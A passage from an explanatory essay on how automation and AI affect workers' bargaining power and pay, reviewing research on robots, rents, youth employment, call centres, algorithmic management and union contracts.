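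A German study deals with that problem better. In *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power*, Byambasuren (2025) estimated that between 1997 and 2018, factory employees in an average plant received 79 cents of each extra euro they brought in. Byambasuren then compared regions whose industries used more or fewer robots. Because local conditions could affect both robot use and wages, he predicted each region's exposure from the spread of robots in other rich European countries.

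More exposure to automation gave employers more power over workers who did routine tasks, but only in parts of East Germany where unions were weaker. Arnoud found the opposite pattern for unions. Both results could hold if strong unions win higher pay, which gives members more to lose, but also stop employers from pushing pay far below what the work is worth. The German measure also counts robots that firms had installed, so it cannot fully separate the effect of the threat of automation from the effect of replacement.

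The threat of automation can even raise pay. Byambasuren cites research on American teamsters of the early 1900s, who drove horse-drawn wagons. As motor trucks threatened to replace wagons, young people avoided the trade, and employers had to pay more to those who still entered it. Fear of automation could likewise protect the pay of the last people to train for a job.

### Why well-paid workers attract machines

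An employer has a stronger reason to buy a machine if workers' pay does not fall when the machine becomes available. In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) studied jobs that pay rents, meaning wages above what the same person could earn elsewhere. A union, a licence or an employer's wish to keep staff loyal can create rents.

Suppose two workers could each earn 100 elsewhere. One's job pays 100, the other's pays 135, and a machine could do either job for 120. Their employer automates only the second job. It saves 15, but the worker loses 35. The economy loses 20, because the machine costs 120 and frees a worker who is worth only 100 elsewhere.

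Acemoglu and Restrepo tested this with American data from 1980 to 2016. They could not observe rents, so they used three signs of them: industries and occupations that paid similar people more, large drops in pay after people lost their jobs, and low quit rates. On average, automation pushed people out of jobs that paid about 35% more than their alternatives. Within the affected groups, the biggest losses were between the 70th and 95th percentiles of pay, where one would expect to find good jobs.

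The loss of these rents accounts for about a fifth of the relative fall in pay among groups exposed to automation. Automation as a whole accounts for 52% of the rise in wage inequality between groups. Its cost savings raised productivity by 3% over the period, but replacing workers whose pay included rents cancelled out 60–90% of that gain.

These losses came from actual replacement. The model holds rents fixed, so it excludes the pay cuts that Leduc and Liu describe. In the example, the worker could have kept the job by accepting 119. Workers who can't or won't accept less keep their full pay until the machine arrives, then lose all of the rent. Employers may therefore be more likely to automate the jobs of workers who have won bargaining power but can't defend it.

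### Young Americans in exposed jobs

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) reported a 16% relative fall in employment among Americans aged 22–25 in occupations exposed to AI, after allowing for changes that affected each firm as a whole. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues extended the study to June 2026 and switched to a simpler measure. They used monthly records from the payroll company ADP for a fixed set of firms, which together had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees.

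Since November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, employment of people aged 22–25 had fallen by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and risen by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth grew by about 4%.

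Firms mostly made this change by hiring fewer young people rather than pushing more of them out. Base pay hardly changed. Starting pay for young recruits showed no clear link with exposure, while people who stayed with one employer had slightly slower pay growth in exposed jobs. This slower growth is the only hint in these records that AI has weakened people who already have jobs, though base pay excludes bonuses and shares, which employers may find easier to cut.

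AI may not have caused the whole gap. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates lowers the estimate for the most exposed fifth from 18% to 9%. Exposed occupations also boomed during the pandemic, and about 13 points of their 30-point relative fall since mid-2020 only reversed that boom. Between 2022 and 2024, a large government survey showed a gap of about 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero, while the ADP records showed a gap of 13 points.

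Other findings do point to AI. The gap kept growing long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when the researchers leave out technology firms or account for remote work. Young people lost ground mainly in occupations where Claude's users tend to hand over whole tasks, and not in those where users mostly work alongside it.

If AI is responsible, it first hurt people who had no job to bargain over, as in pyramid replacement, which begins with a hiring freeze. Older workers kept their jobs and most of their pay. But hiring and departures have both fallen since 2022 across all age groups, whether or not the jobs are exposed to AI, so workers who threaten to quit have fewer places to go.

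### What Danish records can and cannot detect

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, an update of their *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) identified which workers and employers had adopted AI. They surveyed 25,000 Danes at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists and software developers, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They then compared how adopters and similar non-adopters had fared since ChatGPT appeared.

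By December 2024, the average effect of chatbots on earnings and hours was close to zero, and the estimates rule out effects larger than 2%. This held even for people who used chatbots daily. But at workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI's output. Users were also more likely to have changed occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers'.

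Employment of young Danes in occupations exposed to AI also weakened, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. AI may have had little to do with it, or employers without AI may have hired less because they expected to need fewer people soon.

The Danish method cannot rule out the second reading, because the threat of replacement affects both workers who adopt AI and those who don't. If every accountant in Denmark earned 3% less because employers knew AI could do their work, comparing the two groups would show no effect. The results are strong evidence that using AI has not caused large losses, but they provide little evidence about whether its existence has lowered pay for everyone in an occupation. The data also end before AI agents became capable of much longer tasks.

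One comparison of American occupations does show what we would expect if the threat of automation held down wages. Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026) describes a paper by economists at the investment company Apollo. After 2023, real wage growth was 6.7 percentage points lower in occupations highly exposed to AI than in those with little exposure. According to Fortune (2026), employment in the exposed occupations did not change, and one of the economists concluded that companies were keeping the gains from AI by holding down wages. But wages in exposed occupations could have fallen behind for other reasons, and the ADP records show much smaller differences in pay.

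AI seems to have made few people more likely to ask for a raise. In the Boston Fed's *Workers’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, 14% of a group of optimistic workers said they had become more likely to do so since AI arrived in their industry. That group was 6% of the sample, so these workers made up less than 1% of everyone surveyed.

Earlier machines probably weakened some workers before replacing them. The evidence that AI leads employers to hire fewer beginners is stronger than the evidence that it leads them to pay experienced staff less.

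### Call centres

Customer support should be among the first jobs that AI affects. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts the world's call-centre workforce 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The workforce has shrunk year on year for eight straight quarters, after growing in every earlier quarter since 2009. The decline began in rich countries.

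People who leave these jobs rarely gain much. In middle-income countries, only 10.8% of those who move go into technical support, software or similar work, where median pay is 7–13% higher. Half go into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. Because the alternatives are poor, workers who stay also have less bargaining power.

Yet call centres and related business services in the Philippines added about 60,000 workers in 2025, growing nearly 4% to 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). This figure comes from the industry's own association and covers more than call centres, so it doesn't necessarily contradict Revelio Labs. AI may still have displaced some workers, since the industry might have grown faster without it. American proposals to discourage offshoring could also slow hiring, and that slowdown could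 be mistaken for an effect of AI.

AI may be moving some of this work abroad. An economist told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labour more easily when language is less of a barrier. An American call-centre worker could then lose bargaining power to a Filipino worker who uses AI, long before AI could do the job alone.

### Management by algorithm

Employers can also use AI to weaken people whose jobs it cannot do. Algorithmic management is the use of software to hand out tasks, set shifts, judge performance, influence pay or recommend discipline. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) reports that in an October 2026 survey of small and medium-sized EU companies, 42% already used AI or algorithmic management, and 36% named performance monitoring among their uses.

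Workers who are afraid to strike can still pressure their employer by slowing down, but monitoring software that times every task removes that leverage. Aloisi and De Stefano warn that employers can also use this monitoring to deter union activity.

Setting pay individually divides workers. Software might give each person a different bonus, using data that only the employer sees. Workers then struggle to tell whether the firm underpays them, and a demand that would help one worker may not help another.

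Software can also make workers easier to replace with other workers. Suppose a new warehouse worker produces $100 less a day than an experienced one for the first 30 days. Each resignation then costs the employer $3,000 in lost output. If a headset that gives step-by-step instructions cuts the learning period to three days, that cost falls to $300. AI assistants may have a similar effect in offices. The Straits Times cites research in which an assistant helped customer support staff resolve 15% more issues an hour, with the largest gains for the least experienced. This makes beginners more valuable, but it also means employers lose less when an experienced worker quits.

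Workers may struggle to challenge such a system because their employer doesn't fully understand it. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) notes that the data, documentation and expertise may belong to several suppliers. Even if a union persuades a manager, the manager may have no power to change the software.

The EU survey counts companies, and nobody has yet established how much algorithmic management reduces pay.

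### What unions have won and what they want

Some unions have used their leverage while they still have it. The East Coast dockworkers won their ban on fully automated equipment this way. After a 148-day strike in 2023, Hollywood writers won a contract that stops studios from requiring them to use AI and from treating AI-written text as source material, a practice that could have reduced the writers' credit and pay. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, written with an institute of the main American union federation, reports that unions have also won limits on surveillance and protection against displacement.

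A union contract protects workers only until it expires, and by then employers' threats to replace them with AI may be more convincing. It also doesn't protect workers who have no union. The Economic Policy Institute therefore backs the PRO Act, a bill that would make it easier to unionise. The bill would also ban employers from permanently replacing strikers, and courts might have to decide whether the ban covers giving strikers' work to AI.

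Sectoral bargaining would go further by setting terms for a whole industry. No firm could then abandon the terms to undercut the others, as it could under the voluntary agreements in the AI layoff trap. Foreign competitors and new firms with few staff could still undercut them all.

The TUC, Britain's union federation, argues that sectoral bargaining makes workers more willing to accept AI, and notes that Nordic countries have some of the highest rates of AI adoption. This is weak evidence, because these countries differ from Britain in many other ways. Sectoral agreements can also lose coverage, as in Germany, where the share of employees they covered fell from 59% in 2000 to 48% in 2011, according to Byambasuren.

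The EU official responsible hoped that in early December 2026 the European Commission would adopt a Quality Jobs Act with a chapter on algorithmic management. Parliament and the member states would then have to agree to it. The strongest current rules cover only platform work, such as food delivery through an app, and an algorithmic management system can comply with privacy law while setting workers impossible targets.

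Aloisi and De Stefano want the act to ban the monitoring of union activity, guarantee that a person can review automated decisions, and keep employers responsible for software they buy. They also want unions to bargain over a system's design, because workers who hear about it only shortly before installation have no real influence. They cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consultation improved workers' jobs without losing the productivity gains. If that holds more widely, employers have a reason to bargain even with workers who cannot force them to.

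### Separating AI from a weak labour market

In the bargaining formula, a weak labour market lowers what workers could earn elsewhere, while AI raises what the firm could make without them. Either one reduces pay, so falling pay alone cannot reveal the cause. The explanations do differ in where the losses should appear:

| Cause | Firms that use AI | Firms that could use AI but do not | Jobs that AI cannot do |
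|---|---|---|---|
| Weak labour market | Pay and hiring weaken | Pay and hiring weaken | Pay and hiring weaken |
| AI replaces workers | Hiring falls | Little change at first | Little change at first |
| AI is a credible threat | Pay weakens | Pay weakens | Little change |

To fill in this table, researchers would need data on quits and rival job offers, as well as payroll records that include bonuses and are linked to what each employer has installed and what it would cost to install more. If exposed workers' pay fell in towns where other employers were struggling to hire, a weak labour market would be an unlikely cause. A slump confined to office work could still be mistaken for the effect of a threat from AI, so the best comparisons would be between office jobs that AI can do and similar ones that it cannot.

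Union contracts could provide a cleaner test. Unions and employers set expiry dates years ahead, without knowing when an AI company will release a better model. Researchers could compare contracts renewed just before AI became able to do a job with similar contracts renewed just after. If the later contracts were worse for workers even at employers that had not installed AI, the threat of automation alone would have weakened those workers' bargaining position. A single new model may have too small an effect to detect, so researchers would need many contracts and a record of what AI could do, and at what price, on the day each one was signed.
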